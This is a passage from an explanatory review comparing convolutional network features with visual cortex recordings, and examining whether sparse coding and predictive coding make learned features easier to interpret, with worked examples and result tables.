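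The fifth of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers scored highest, at 51.6%. The first layer, the one usually compared with V1, reached only 31%. Part of that gap is due to receptive field size. A first-layer unit covers 3 pixels across, while a fifth-layer unit covers 24, or about 0.68 degrees of the visual field, which roughly matches the V1 cells. When Cadena and colleagues rescaled the images, the best layer shifted toward the one with receptive fields of the right size, but the fifth layer at the original scale still scored highest overall. It also outperformed models based on classical theories of V1, including simple linear filters and hand-designed wavelets.

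A convolutional network trained directly on the recordings did about as well as VGG-19, without learning to recognise objects. The main advantage of the pretrained features was needing only about a fifth of the data.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) studied a network that matched people on several recognition tasks. Its top layer predicted IT responses well, and its middle layers predicted V4 responses, though they had not fitted the network itself to any recordings. Across the models they compared, those that categorised objects better also predicted IT cells better. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports the same ordering in another network. After correction for noise, the typical correlation between predicted and recorded responses was highest in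 a middle layer for V4 (0.95) and in a later layer for IT (0.88).

Brain-Score turned such comparisons into a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match recordings from several visual areas and behaviour in recognition tasks. Readers can easily overinterpret a high rank, because the score of an unrestricted linear fit is no evidence that single units are interpretable. Suppose one unit, a, responds exactly like a recorded cell, and another unit, b, responds to something else. If we replace them with the mixtures p = 0.6a + 0.8b and q = −0.8a + 0.6b, neither mixture behaves like the cell, but 0.6p − 0.8q equals a, so a linear fit predicts the cell just as well as before. The rotated AlexNet units that matched so few concepts were mixtures of this kind.

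The penalty on non-zero weights makes the fit more specific because it favours individual units over mixtures. Even so, Cadena and colleagues needed about 20 of the 256 feature maps to account for 82% of the fitted weights' energy, so on average a V1 cell corresponds to a mixture of units.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, tried matching features one to one with small blocks of brain tissue. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of six image models, only one of which, a ResNet-50 from CLIP, is convolutional. They compared the resulting features with brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The scans measure blood oxygen in these blocks, called voxels, which each contain a great many cells. For each voxel, they picked the most similar feature, using a score that is close to an ordinary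 correlation because they standardised both sets of responses.

The best match across all models had a correlation of 0.76, the figure in the abstract, but the average over voxels was only about 0.24, and 0.23 for the ResNet alone. A correlation of 0.24 explains about 6% of a voxel's variance, though noise in the scans must account for some of the rest. In one of the transformers, the features closest to face-selective voxels had faces in their top images, and the same was true for bodies, scenes, words and food. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only five top images per feature.

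### Images designed to drive a cell

A model can predict a cell's responses to photographs for the wrong reasons, because many properties of photographs occur together. A harder test is to synthesise an image that the model predicts will excite a chosen cell, then show the image to the animal. The image is optimised to give an extreme prediction, so any error in the model is likely to produce an image that fails to excite the cell.

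Bashivan and colleagues (2019) designed images in this way using a network model of cells in macaque V4. Ponce and colleagues (2019) did not use a model of the cell. An image generator produced pictures, the experimenters measured the cell's firing rate for each, and a search algorithm used these rates to choose the next batch.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used the first approach on mouse V1. They recorded cells while awake mice viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained convolutional networks overnight to predict each cell's responses. For every cell, they synthesised one most exciting image and 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at or above 85% of the maximum. They showed these images to the same mice the next day. On average, the varied images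 produced 75% of the measured response to the most exciting image. The team also tested control images made by randomly changing the most exciting image. These differed less from it, pixel by pixel, than the varied images did, but produced only 55% of the varied images' response.

This is good evidence that the fitted networks capture what the cells respond to. It is weaker evidence about image classifiers, because the fitted networks learned their features from the recordings.

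Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared cortical recordings and classifier units more directly. They ran the search with two image generators at once, in 154 sessions with two macaques. DeePSim mostly produces texture-like patterns without whole objects, and BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects. A session counted as a success if the search significantly raised the firing rate at the recording site. In the posterior part of IT (PIT), the two generators did about equally well:

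| Area | Successes with DeePSim | Successes with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

They then ran the same search on units in convolutional networks. The DeePSim images produced higher activations in every layer, including the one that outputs the class scores. The gap narrowed toward the top of the network but, unlike in PIT, didn't close.

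Timing may explain part of the difference. PIT responded more strongly to the texture-like images between 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and more strongly to the object images from about 110 milliseconds, whereas a standard convolutional network computes only one response to each image. The two generators also differ in design and training, and Wang and Ponce did not isolate which of these differences matters. Still, they found a mismatch between classifiers and IT that a good linear fit can hide, and they recommend supplementing benchmarks such as Brain-Score with causal tests of this kind.

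### High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 and in mice

Neuroscientists already knew of cells that detect edges, so edge detectors were expected in convolutional networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious feature. In a layer about a third of the way through InceptionV1, fifteen units respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse or blurred patterns on the other. Many of the photographs that activate these units most strongly show a sharp object in front of an out-of-focus background.

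The network builds high-low frequency detectors from two groups of units in the previous layer, one that responds to fine patterns and one that responds to coarse patterns, both mostly regardless of orientation. Each detector has positive weights for the fine-pattern group on one side and negative weights on the other, and the reverse for the coarse-pattern group. Tests with artificial images containing two frequencies confirmed that each detector responds to a limited range of orientations and that together they cover the full circle. In the next layer, they contribute mainly to detectors of object boundaries. Similar units appear at 29% to 33% of the depth of AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50.

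Five years later, Ding and colleagues reported a similar arrangement in mouse V1. For many cells, the varied images revealed a receptive field with two parts. One part responded to almost any crop from a particular texture, while the other needed a fixed pattern. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen cells, the texture part had the finer detail, and about 5% showed the opposite. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

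Tests in the animals supported the two-part structure. Images that combined a fixed pattern with random texture crops produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, but images made of texture crops alone produced 31%. The evidence on frequency is less direct because it comes from the fitted networks. When the team filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes, the fitted models of 39% of the cells responded most to a boundary where only the frequency changed, and those of another 38% responded most to a boundary where the orientation changed too.

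The low-frequency half also differs. InceptionV1's detectors respond to coarse patterns in general, whereas the mouse cells need a specific one. Replacing that pattern with random patches of photographs cut their response to 55%. So mouse V1 contains something closely related to the InceptionV1 units, but whether it is the same feature depends on how much weight one gives the fixed pattern. A more direct test would be to show the same two-frequency images to the network and the mice and compare the response curves.

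### From resemblance to interpretability

Gabor-like filters are weak evidence of what a network has learned, because very different training objectives produce them. Olshausen and Field showed that sparse coding does so, and Sparse Deep Predictive Coding also learns edge detectors without labels. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* describes a network trained only to predict upcoming visual input from recent input. The network developed units like V1's simple and complex cells and predicted V1 responses to films of natural scenes at least as well as image classifiers did. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model* describes a recurrent version that also reproduced the mix of simple-like and complex-like responses in macaque V1 and V2.

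Convolutional networks and the visual cortex probably both develop edge detectors because images are full of edges. Researchers can still interpret an edge filter without knowing which objective produced it, since it detects edges either way. If many objectives lead to the same filter, researchers can also expect to find it in other networks. But the resemblance can't show that the network and the cortex use their edge detectors for the same purpose.

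Prediction scores should also be compared with those of an untrained network. A network with random weights still has thousands of local filters, rectification, and receptive fields that grow with depth, and a linear fit can often find a useful combination of the filters' outputs. The difference between the trained and untrained scores is the contribution of training. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared trained networks with an untrained one of the same architecture. In most of the trained networks, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the one that best predicted V1, while in the untrained network the same layer was best for both. This supports the claim that training produces the cortical ordering, although networks trained on some tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, also lacked it.

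Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) supported Yamins and colleagues' link between accuracy and similarity to IT in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. They measured how differently each of 37 models responded to every pair of images, then compared these differences with those in human and monkey IT. Models that categorised better were more similar to IT. Linsley and colleagues later found that better classifiers sometimes matched IT worse. Both findings can be true if learning to recognise objects at all makes a network more similar to IT, but the last gains in accuracy come from cues that primates rely on less. Wang and Ponce's finding that network units respond strongly to texture-like images would fit this explanation, but does not prove it.

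The weakest premise of the comparison is that cortical cells are themselves easy to interpret. Matching a network unit to a cell that is hard to interpret would not explain the unit. Wang and Ponce point out that a single cell may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. In Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Wang says that calling a cell that responds to a cat a "cat neuron" is tempting but "can also be a trap", because people chose the test images. Using an automatic score, Klindt and colleagues found that combinations of cells were often easier to interpret than single cells.

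Wang and Ponce reply that the images may share a small local feature that people overlook, such as a curved edge. They estimated maps of which parts of the synthesised images drove each recording site. The maps for the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 within the same site and 0.004 between different sites. The images were also slightly more similar within a site (0.414 against 0.397 on a network-based measure). These differences are statistically reliable but small, so they are compatible with some cells responding to several unrelated things.

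A match with the cortex is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as proof of what a unit does. In a network, researchers can record any unit's response to any image, read its weights and switch it off, which nobody can do with a whole visual cortex. They used synthesised images, response curves and weights to describe high-low frequency detectors five years before Ding and colleagues reported similar cells in mice.

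## Do sparsity constraints make learned features easier to interpret?

Sparse coding describes each image with as few elements as possible from a learned set. Olshausen and Field (1996) proposed it in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* to explain simple cells in V1, not to make networks interpretable. They conjectured that a few components from a large set can describe any natural image. If so, a short description might pick out the parts that make up an image.

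### The objective

In its usual form, sparse coding takes an image patch x, written as a list of pixel values, and minimises

½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are small image patterns called elements, or atoms. The code a has one number per element, and Da rebuilds the patch by adding up the elements in those amounts. The first term is half the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values in the code, multiplied by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. Every element must have a norm of 1. Otherwise, doubling an element and halving its number in the code would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

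Counting the non-zero numbers in a code would measure sparsity more directly, but would make finding the best code intractable in general. *On Multi-Layer Basis Pursuit, Efficient Algorithms and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sulam, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) describes the sum of absolute values as the standard substitute. This penalty favours the code (1, 0) over (0.71, 0.71) because their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42, whereas a sum of squares would barely distinguish them.

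A sparsity penalty also singles out particular dictionary elements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without the penalty, many solutions are equivalent, because rotating the code and undoing the rotation in the dictionary gives the same reconstruction. The penalty rules out most rotations, since they spread activity over more elements.

Training alternates between two steps:

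1. Inference holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best code for each patch.
2. The dictionary update holds the codes fixed and changes the elements slightly to reduce the average reconstruction error.

A common method for the inference step is iterative soft thresholding, or ISTA. It starts with a code of zeros and repeats

a ← S(a + Dᵀ(x − Da)/L), with threshold t = λ/L

S(z) = sign(z) · max(|z| − t, 0)

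Here x − Da is the part of the patch that the code does not yet explain, and multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each element matches it. L, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, keeps the steps from overshooting. Soft thresholding, S, then moves every number toward zero by t and sets any number within t of zero to zero. With t = 0.1, it turns 0.5 into 0.4, −0.5 into −0.4 and 0.05 into 0.

### Competition between overlapping elements

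Suppose a dictionary has two unit-norm elements, d₁ and d₂, with inner product 0.8. If the input is d₁, plain filtering takes the input's inner product with each element and gives 1 and 0.8. Sparse coding with λ = 0.1 gives 0.9 and 0.

In this case L is 1.8. The first ISTA step gives coefficients of 0.5 for d₁ and 0.39 for d₂, and the next gives 0.55 and 0.34. As d₁ accounts for more of the input, less remains for d₂ to explain, and the coefficient of d₂ reaches zero at the nineteenth step. Once the coefficient of d₁ is 0.9, the unexplained remainder is 0.1d₁. Its inner product with d₁ is 0.1, which exactly balances the penalty. Its inner product with d₂ is 0.08, which is less than the penalty, so d₂ stays at zero. The penalty also reduces the coefficient of d₁ from the correct value of 1 to 0.9.

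Now suppose the input is a weaker copy of d₂:

| Input | Plain filtering | Sparse code, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0 |
| 0.8d₂ | 0.64 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.7 |

The filter for d₂ gives 0.8 both times, so that activation alone can't tell us whether the image contained d₂ or something similar. In the sparse code, d₂ is active only if it accounts for part of the image that d₁ does not, so an active element is better evidence that its pattern is present.

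But this makes a unit's response harder to predict from its picture. Someone who saw how closely a picture of d₂ matches the input d₁ would expect a strong response, but there is none. To predict correctly, they would need to know which other elements are in the dictionary. Olshausen and Field observed a mild version of this when they mapped each unit's receptive field with small spots. The result was very similar to the unit's dictionary element but not identical, mainly because competition had made the unit more selective.

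### What sparse coding learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary of 192 elements on 16×16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs. They first filtered the photographs so that coarse structure would not dominate the reconstruction error. The dictionary stabilized after about 400,000 patches. Most elements were oriented edges or stripes confined to one part of the patch, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales.

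The elements resembled simple cells but were less elongated, on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2 for the cells. They also responded to a narrower range of spatial frequencies, 1.1 octaves on average against about 1.5. The main run used log(1 + a²) as the sparsity penalty, but the exact choice mattered little, and absolute values gave similar results.

Principal component analysis produced patterns spread over the whole image patch, and most of them did not resemble the receptive field of any known cell. This suggests that accurate reconstruction alone does not produce local edge features. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity, because principal components must also be at right angles to one another.

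Olshausen and Field also generated artificial images from known components: single pixels, striped gratings or overlapping Gabor functions. Starting from random elements, the algorithm recovered the components in all three cases. This is good evidence that sparse coding can find the true parts of images made from a few parts. Photographs have no known components to check against, so learned elements that look tidy are weaker evidence that the algorithm has found the true parts.

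### From patches to layers

A dictionary for separate patches needs a different element for the same edge at each position. Convolutional sparse coding avoids this by reusing each filter across the whole image:

x ≈ d₁ ∗ a₁ + d₂ ∗ a₂ + … + d_C ∗ a_C

The star stands for convolution, and each a is now a map of where to add a copy of the filter and how strongly. According to the 2024 review *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network*, filters learned this way produce less redundancy between nearby positions than filters learned from patches.

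Zeiler and colleagues stacked layers of this kind in their deconvolutional networks of 2010. These learned features from unlabelled images, unlike the later deconvnet, which only projects a trained classifier's activations back to pixels. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, gave the stacked version a formal definition, multi-layer convolutional sparse coding:

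x = D₁a₁, a₁ = D₂a₂, a₂ = D₃a₃, and so on, with every code sparse

The first code describes the image, and each later code describes the code before it. Papyan and colleagues call the first-layer elements "atoms" and their combinations "molecules".

In *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017) trained a three-layer version, with 32, 128 and 1,024 filters, on handwritten digits. The first layer learned small edges and blobs, the second slightly more complex edges, and the third whole digits or parts of digits. They set λ so that about 15 numbers in the deepest code were non-zero for each digit. They also made the connections between layers sparse, with 99% of the weights in the second dictionary and 99.8% in the third equal to zero. A reader can therefore trace how a few edges form part of a digit, which is much harder when each filter combines hundreds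 of others.

#### Is a classifier's forward pass a sparse code?

Papyan and colleagues noticed that an ordinary convolutional layer already carries out one step of soft thresholding. If the code starts at zero, the step size is 1 and negative numbers are not allowed, the update becomes

a = max(Dᵀx − β, 0) = ReLU(Dᵀx − β)

This step convolves its input with the filters in D, adds a constant −β and rectifies the result. Running a network from input to output therefore amounts to estimating the codes one layer at a time, in one step each.

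Sulam, Papyan and colleagues call this a "very crude" way to find the codes, and the two-element example shows why. For the input d₁, one step with β = 0.1 gives coefficients of 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0. Raising β to 0.8 reduces the coefficient of d₂ to 0 but leaves that of d₁ at only 0.2. The elements compete when each step subtracts what the code already explains, but a single step starting from zero has nothing to subtract.

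Theory guarantees the right active elements only when there are few of them and they overlap little. If μ is the largest inner product between any two elements, even more thorough search methods need the number of active elements in each neighbourhood to be below

½(1 + 1/μ)

With μ = 0.1, up to five elements can be active. But the 3×3 vertical-edge filter and a copy of it moved down by one row have an overlap of 0.67, which lowers the limit to 1.25, or one active element. This is a worst-case limit, and real searches may do better. The guarantees for simple thresholding are weaker because they also depend on how much the active elements differ in strength.

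Sulam, Papyan and colleagues tested the layer-by-layer approach on 500 digits that they had rebuilt from known codes. After they added a little noise, a layer-by-layer search recovered only a small fraction of the correct active elements, even though it was more thorough than a single thresholding step and was given the number of elements to find. Searching for the deepest code first and deriving the others from it made almost no mistakes. The layer-by-layer search had found different first-layer codes that were just as sparse and fitted the noisy image better, so a sparse code that fits an image accurately can still contain the wrong elements.

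The theory also assumes that a layer's filters can reconstruct the layer's input. Ordinary training does not require this, so the similarity between the formulas is no evidence that AlexNet's activations are a good sparse code.

Running more steps brings a network closer to real sparse coding, and Sulam, Aberdam and colleagues found that it also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their ordinary network reached 79.00%. Repeating the steps across all the sparse coding layers raised this to 82.93% without adding weights. A network of the same depth that could learn separate filters for each repeated layer reached 81.48%, so depth alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

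### Sparse features that are hard to name

The penalty limits how much activity a code contains, but nothing in the objective refers to human concepts. Suppose stripes and savanna are two non-overlapping patterns and a photograph contains both. If each pattern has its own element with a value of 1, the total penalty is 2λ. A single element that combines them needs a value of 1.41 to give the same reconstruction, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a combined element if the two patterns often occur together.

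A larger dictionary might have separate elements for stripes, savanna, and the two together. A photograph of a zebra on the savanna would then activate the combined element but not the stripe element, even though the image contains stripes. The label "stripe detector" would fit every image that activates the stripe element, but it would wrongly predict that the zebra photograph does too.

The size of a dictionary affects what its elements represent. A dictionary with no more elements than the input has dimensions mostly learns Gabor-like filters, while a larger one can also learn corners, curves and crosses. But when Wu and colleagues trained convolutional dictionaries with 16 to 256 filters on natural scenes, they found that beyond a certain size, the additional filters were mostly redundant.

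The choice of λ also affects interpretability. Take the input d₁ + 0.3d₂, with the same overlapping elements as before. With λ = 0.1, the code is 0.94 and 0.24, so both parts are visible. With λ = 0.6, it is 0.64 and 0, so the weaker part has disappeared. *From Approximation to Emergence* reports that too little sparsity mixes features together, too much discards information, and the most interpretable results lie somewhere in between. No formula gives the right value of λ.

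A second training run might also find different features. When the dictionary is fixed, the objective is convex, so any locally optimal code is also globally optimal. Learning the dictionary and codes together has no such guarantee, and different random starts can lead to different dictionaries. Even equivalent dictionaries may differ in the order or signs of their elements, so researchers have to match the elements before comparing runs. An element that appears in only one run may still be useful for describing images, but treating it as one of their natural parts would be risky.

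### Classifiers trained to be sparse

For a long time, sparse models could not match the accuracy of ordinary networks on large collections of photographs. *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced convolutional layers in a ResNet with layers that solve the sparse coding problem for their input. The whole network, called SDNet, was trained on labelled images, and the paper reports accuracy and training time similar to ResNet's on ImageNet.

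Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, went further and let the network learn a separate λ for each sparse layer. They compared the resulting network, TA-CSC, with ResNet-18 and SDNet on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy | Memory | Training speed (images per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.98% | 24.1 GB | 2,100 |
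| SDNet-18 | 69.47% | 37.6 GB | 1,800 |
| TA-CSC, first layer only | 71.12% | 39.7 GB | 1,689 |
| TA-CSC, all convolutional layers | 72.53% | 88.6 GB | 153 |

Sparsity did not reduce accuracy here, but making every convolutional layer sparse slowed training by a factor of about 14. Some of the accuracy advantage could come from extra computation rather than sparsity itself. Each sparse layer runs two rounds of inference, and increasing this to eight raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.18% to 96.93%.

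The sparse networks also performed better on noisy images. On ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, ResNet-18 scored 22.73% and the fully sparse TA-CSC scored 27.22%. Adjusting λ on 100 unlabelled noisy images raised TA-CSC's score to 30.96%. Dai and colleagues had already found that noisier images call for a larger λ, which makes sense because a larger penalty on activity stops the code from using elements to reproduce the noise.

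Neither result tests readability. Dai and colleagues base their claim of better interpretability on the network's design, in which each sparse layer has the stated purpose of approximating its input with a few elements. Qin and colleagues call the learned values of λ interpretable because they show how strongly each layer compresses its input, with later layers generally compressing more. The design and the λ values help explain what a layer does as a whole, but not what any one of its elements responds to.

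*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests readability more directly. The researchers trained image classifiers with a penalty on the absolute activations of the layer just before the class scores. In almost all cases, the penalty made the units clearer, less redundant and less polysemantic by automatic measures. This is the best evidence here that sparsity helps in image classifiers, but it covers only one layer, and automatic measures can miss what people would find confusing.

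*Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes a stricter comparison between two language models of the same width, one that keeps only its strongest activations and one that is dense. For each of 100 randomly chosen units, another language model wrote a description based on the text that activated the unit most, then used it to predict whether each of 20 new examples would activate the unit. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse network and 66.7% for the dense one, where guessing would give 50%. The difference can't come from having more units, because the widths were equal, and the test measures how well the descriptions predict activations on new examples rather than how the top examples look. It is uncertain whether the gain would be as large in a convolutional network.

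Sparser features are not always easier to interpret, even within one network. *From What to How* (2025) studied sparse autoencoders fitted to CLIP and found that features active on more images tended to be clearer, contrary to the common assumption that sparsity helps interpretation. A rarely active feature may respond to something specific or to a handful of images with nothing obvious in common.

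## What does predictive coding add to a hierarchy of sparse features?

If each sparse layer finds its code before the next layer starts, later layers cannot correct an early mistake. This happened in the layer-by-layer search on noisy digits. Predictive coding adds feedback connections from each layer to the one below.

### Predictions go down, errors go up

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a hierarchical version in 1999, in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex*. It offers a reason why the cortex has so many connections from higher visual areas back to lower ones. The network repeats three steps for each image:

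1. Each layer uses its current activity to predict the activity of the layer below. The lowest layer predicts the image itself.
2. The network subtracts each prediction from the actual activity, which leaves a prediction error.
3. Each layer changes its activity to reduce two errors at once, the one it makes about the layer below and the one the layer above makes about it.

Suppose a first-layer activation r would have to be 1 to match the image, while the second layer predicts 0.4. The two errors are then 1 − r and 0.4 − r. If r starts at 0 and each step moves it by a quarter of their sum, it goes to 0.35, then 0.53, then 0.61, and settles at 0.7, halfway between 0.4 and 1. (In a full network, the second layer would also be revising its prediction during these steps.) Once the activity has settled, the network adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the remaining errors.

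Rao and Ballard's model is best known for explaining end-stopping, in which some V1 cells respond to a short bar inside their receptive field but respond less if the bar extends beyond it. They proposed that these cells signal prediction error. Edges in natural images usually continue, so the second layer predicts the middle of a long bar well and little error remains, whereas a short bar violates the prediction. The model also learned filters like those of simple cells. However, Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities*, note that it had only 20 neurons in the first layer and 32 in the second, and was trained on patches from five photographs. They also note that Rao and Ballard showed only the first-layer filters for the version with a sparsity constraint.

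The form of the filters probably depends more on sparsity than on prediction. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes sparse coding as a special case of predictive coding, with a single layer and an assumption that most activations are close to zero. If activations are instead assumed to follow a bell curve, which amounts to penalising their squares, the learned filters spread over more of the patch. So if predictive coding adds anything to sparse features, it should appear in the second layer, or in how the first layer behaves once it is connected to the second.

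### Sparse Deep Predictive Coding

Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues built a convolutional network to study this, called Sparse Deep Predictive Coding or SDPC. In the notation used for sparse coding, where aᵢ is the code in layer i, Dᵢ is its dictionary and a₀ is the image x, each layer minimises

Lᵢ = ½‖aᵢ₋₁ − Dᵢaᵢ‖² + (k/2)‖aᵢ − Dᵢ₊₁aᵢ₊₁‖² + λᵢ‖aᵢ‖₁

The first term is the layer's error in predicting the layer below. The second is the error in the prediction the layer receives from above, and the third is the usual sparsity penalty. The number k sets the strength of the feedback. At k = 0, the layers solve separate sparse coding problems, one after another. A very large k would force each code to match the prediction from above, which is close to what multi-layer convolutional sparse coding requires.

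The inference step is soft thresholding with one extra term:

aᵢ ← S(aᵢ + ηDᵢᵀ(aᵢ₋₁ − Dᵢaᵢ) − kη(aᵢ − Dᵢ₊₁aᵢ₊₁)), with threshold ηλᵢ

Here η is the step size, and S also sets negative numbers to zero. The second term in the brackets is the feedforward correction, and the third is the feedback correction, which the top layer lacks. All codes start at zero, so the first pass has no feedback and the network behaves like an ordinary convolutional network with rectification. The network then repeats the update until each code changes by less than 0.5%.

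For a single element that overlaps with no other, and with the prediction p from above held fixed, the activation settles at (x + kp − λ)/(1 + k), or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4:

| Part of the image | Input x | Prediction p | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear piece of a contour | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Faint piece of the same contour | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
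| Speck of noise | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Feedback fills in the faint piece and suppresses the speck, although the speck is much stronger in the image. Feedback also weakens the response to the clear piece.

Dictionary learning follows inference. The update for each layer is

Dᵢ ← Dᵢ + η′(aᵢ₋₁ − Dᵢaᵢ)aᵢᵀ

where η′ is a learning rate, after which the network rescales every element to a norm of 1. An element changes only if it was active, and it moves toward whatever the prediction missed. The update uses nothing but the activity of two neighbouring layers, unlike ordinary training, which sends a single classification error back through the whole network.

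#### Turning second-layer features into pictures

A second-layer element is a pattern of weights on 64 first-layer maps, which is hard to interpret directly. Boutin and colleagues project it into the image by multiplying the two dictionaries, D₁D₂. This adds up pictures of the first-layer elements, each scaled by its weight and placed at the position that weight applies to. For example, an element with weights on two vertical edges, one above the other, becomes a picture of a longer vertical edge.

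This is simpler than projecting a classifier's activation back with a deconvnet. Predictions in SDPC are plain weighted sums, so the projection needs no switches or rectification, and the picture is exactly what the element adds to the reconstruction per unit of activation. The picture does not show which images activate the element, because that depends on competition with other elements and, in the first layer, on feedback.

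### What the two layers learned

Boutin and colleagues trained two-layer networks, with 64 elements in the first layer and 128 in the second, on two image collections. STL-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, of which they used 5,000 for training and 1,200 for testing. The Chicago Face Database contains standardised portraits, of which they used 721 for training and 400 for testing. Before training, they evened out the local contrast in both collections and reduced the correlation between pixels.

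The first layers learned Gabor-like edge filters and some coarse filters for texture and colour. When the team fitted Gabor functions to the 64 filters learned from STL-10, 13 of the fits were too poor to use. The second layers differed much more between the collections, containing curves, eyes, noses and mouths when trained on faces but only longer edges when trained on STL-10.

Boutin and colleagues put this down to the variety of the photographs in STL-10, where objects appear at different distances and angles. The portraits are all centred and taken from the front, so an eye looks much the same in each of them. Most of the features people would call meaningful therefore come from the portraits, where the same few parts recur in nearly every image. The network found those parts without labels, which is encouraging, but this is weak evidence that two layers of predictive coding would find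 paws or wheels in ordinary photographs, and they did not find them in STL-10.

### What feedback does to the first layer

To see how the second layer affects the first, Boutin and colleagues took networks trained with k = 1 and changed k during inference. Switching the feedback on made the first layer's code less sparse. The number of active neurons, counting each position in each unit's map as one neuron, rose by 8.7% on STL-10 and 4.7% on faces.

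They then used interaction maps to study what is active around an edge. For a given orientation, they found the ten positions in each image where it was most active and cut out the 9×9 neighbourhood around each one. They measured how far each activation in the neighbourhood exceeded the average elsewhere, combined the orientations into one dominant direction and strength per position, and averaged the result over 1,200 STL-10 images.

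Even without feedback, the neighbouring edges tended to lie on the same straight line or circle as the central one. This resembles the association field, a rule that psychologists inferred from how people pick out contours among scattered line segments. Boutin and colleagues suspect that it simply reflects which edges occur together in photographs. Feedback made the neighbours line up more closely with the central edge, but had no effect on how well they fitted a circle. It also changed the strength of activity:

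| Part of the map | Change with k = 1 | Change with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | −28% | −34% |
| Beyond the ends of the edge | +16% | +25% |

Activity fell slightly to the sides of the edge. These changes have the same directions as in the worked example, and the weaker centre matches Rao and Ballard's end-stopping. Boutin and colleagues compare the changes with recordings from monkeys, in which feedback from higher areas strengthens the response to contours and weakens the response to the background.

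An active first-layer unit is better evidence of a real contour if the rest of the contour supports it. But the unit is also harder to interpret from its picture, which covers only 9×9 pixels, because its response now depends on a wider area. Predicting the response from the picture alone would miss a change of about 30% in the centre, on top of the errors that competition between elements already causes.

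#### Noisy images

Boutin and colleagues also added noise to the test images, without retraining the networks, and projected each layer's code back into an image. They compared the result with the clean original using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. At the highest noise level, the first layer scored as follows:

| Collection | Noisy image itself | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
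|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Faces | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Feedback roughly doubled the score and the differences are statistically reliable, but an image with a similarity of 0.06 is still almost nothing like the original. On clean images the first layer scored close to 0.9, and stronger feedback lowered this slightly. Similarly, a high sparsity penalty helped on very noisy images, but no penalty worked best on clean ones. Boutin and colleagues suggest that feedback strength and the sparsity penalty should adapt to each image.

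### Training with and without feedback

Changing k in a finished network doesn't tell us whether feedback leads to different features. In *Effect of Top-Down Connections in Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2020) therefore trained two-layer networks with and without it, using the same settings for both, on four collections and from seven random starts each. The table gives the average change in squared prediction error that feedback produced as they varied the first layer's sparsity:

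| Collection | First-layer error | Second-layer error |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | +126% | −57% |
| Chicago faces | +110% | −58% |
| Handwritten digits | +100% | −61% |
| AT&T faces | +73% | −44% |

The first layer gave up accuracy so that the second could predict it better. In the example they show, the loss is invisible in the first layer's reconstructions, while the second layer's reconstructions outline the object more clearly. (Boutin and colleagues' preprint of the same paper gives first-layer changes of only −5% to +7%, so the two versions lead to quite different impressions of what feedback costs.)

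The total loss over both layers, including the sparsity penalties, was always lower with feedback, by 10.6% to 19.9% on the Chicago faces. With k = 1, the inference steps of the two layers together reduce exactly this total, whereas without feedback the first layer ignores the second layer's error. It is therefore less surprising than Boutin and colleagues suggest that an added constraint lowers the total. The lower total confirms that the algorithm works, but it is no evidence that the features are better. The gain in speed is more informative. In one example from STL-10, the network settled after 75 steps with feedback and 155 without.

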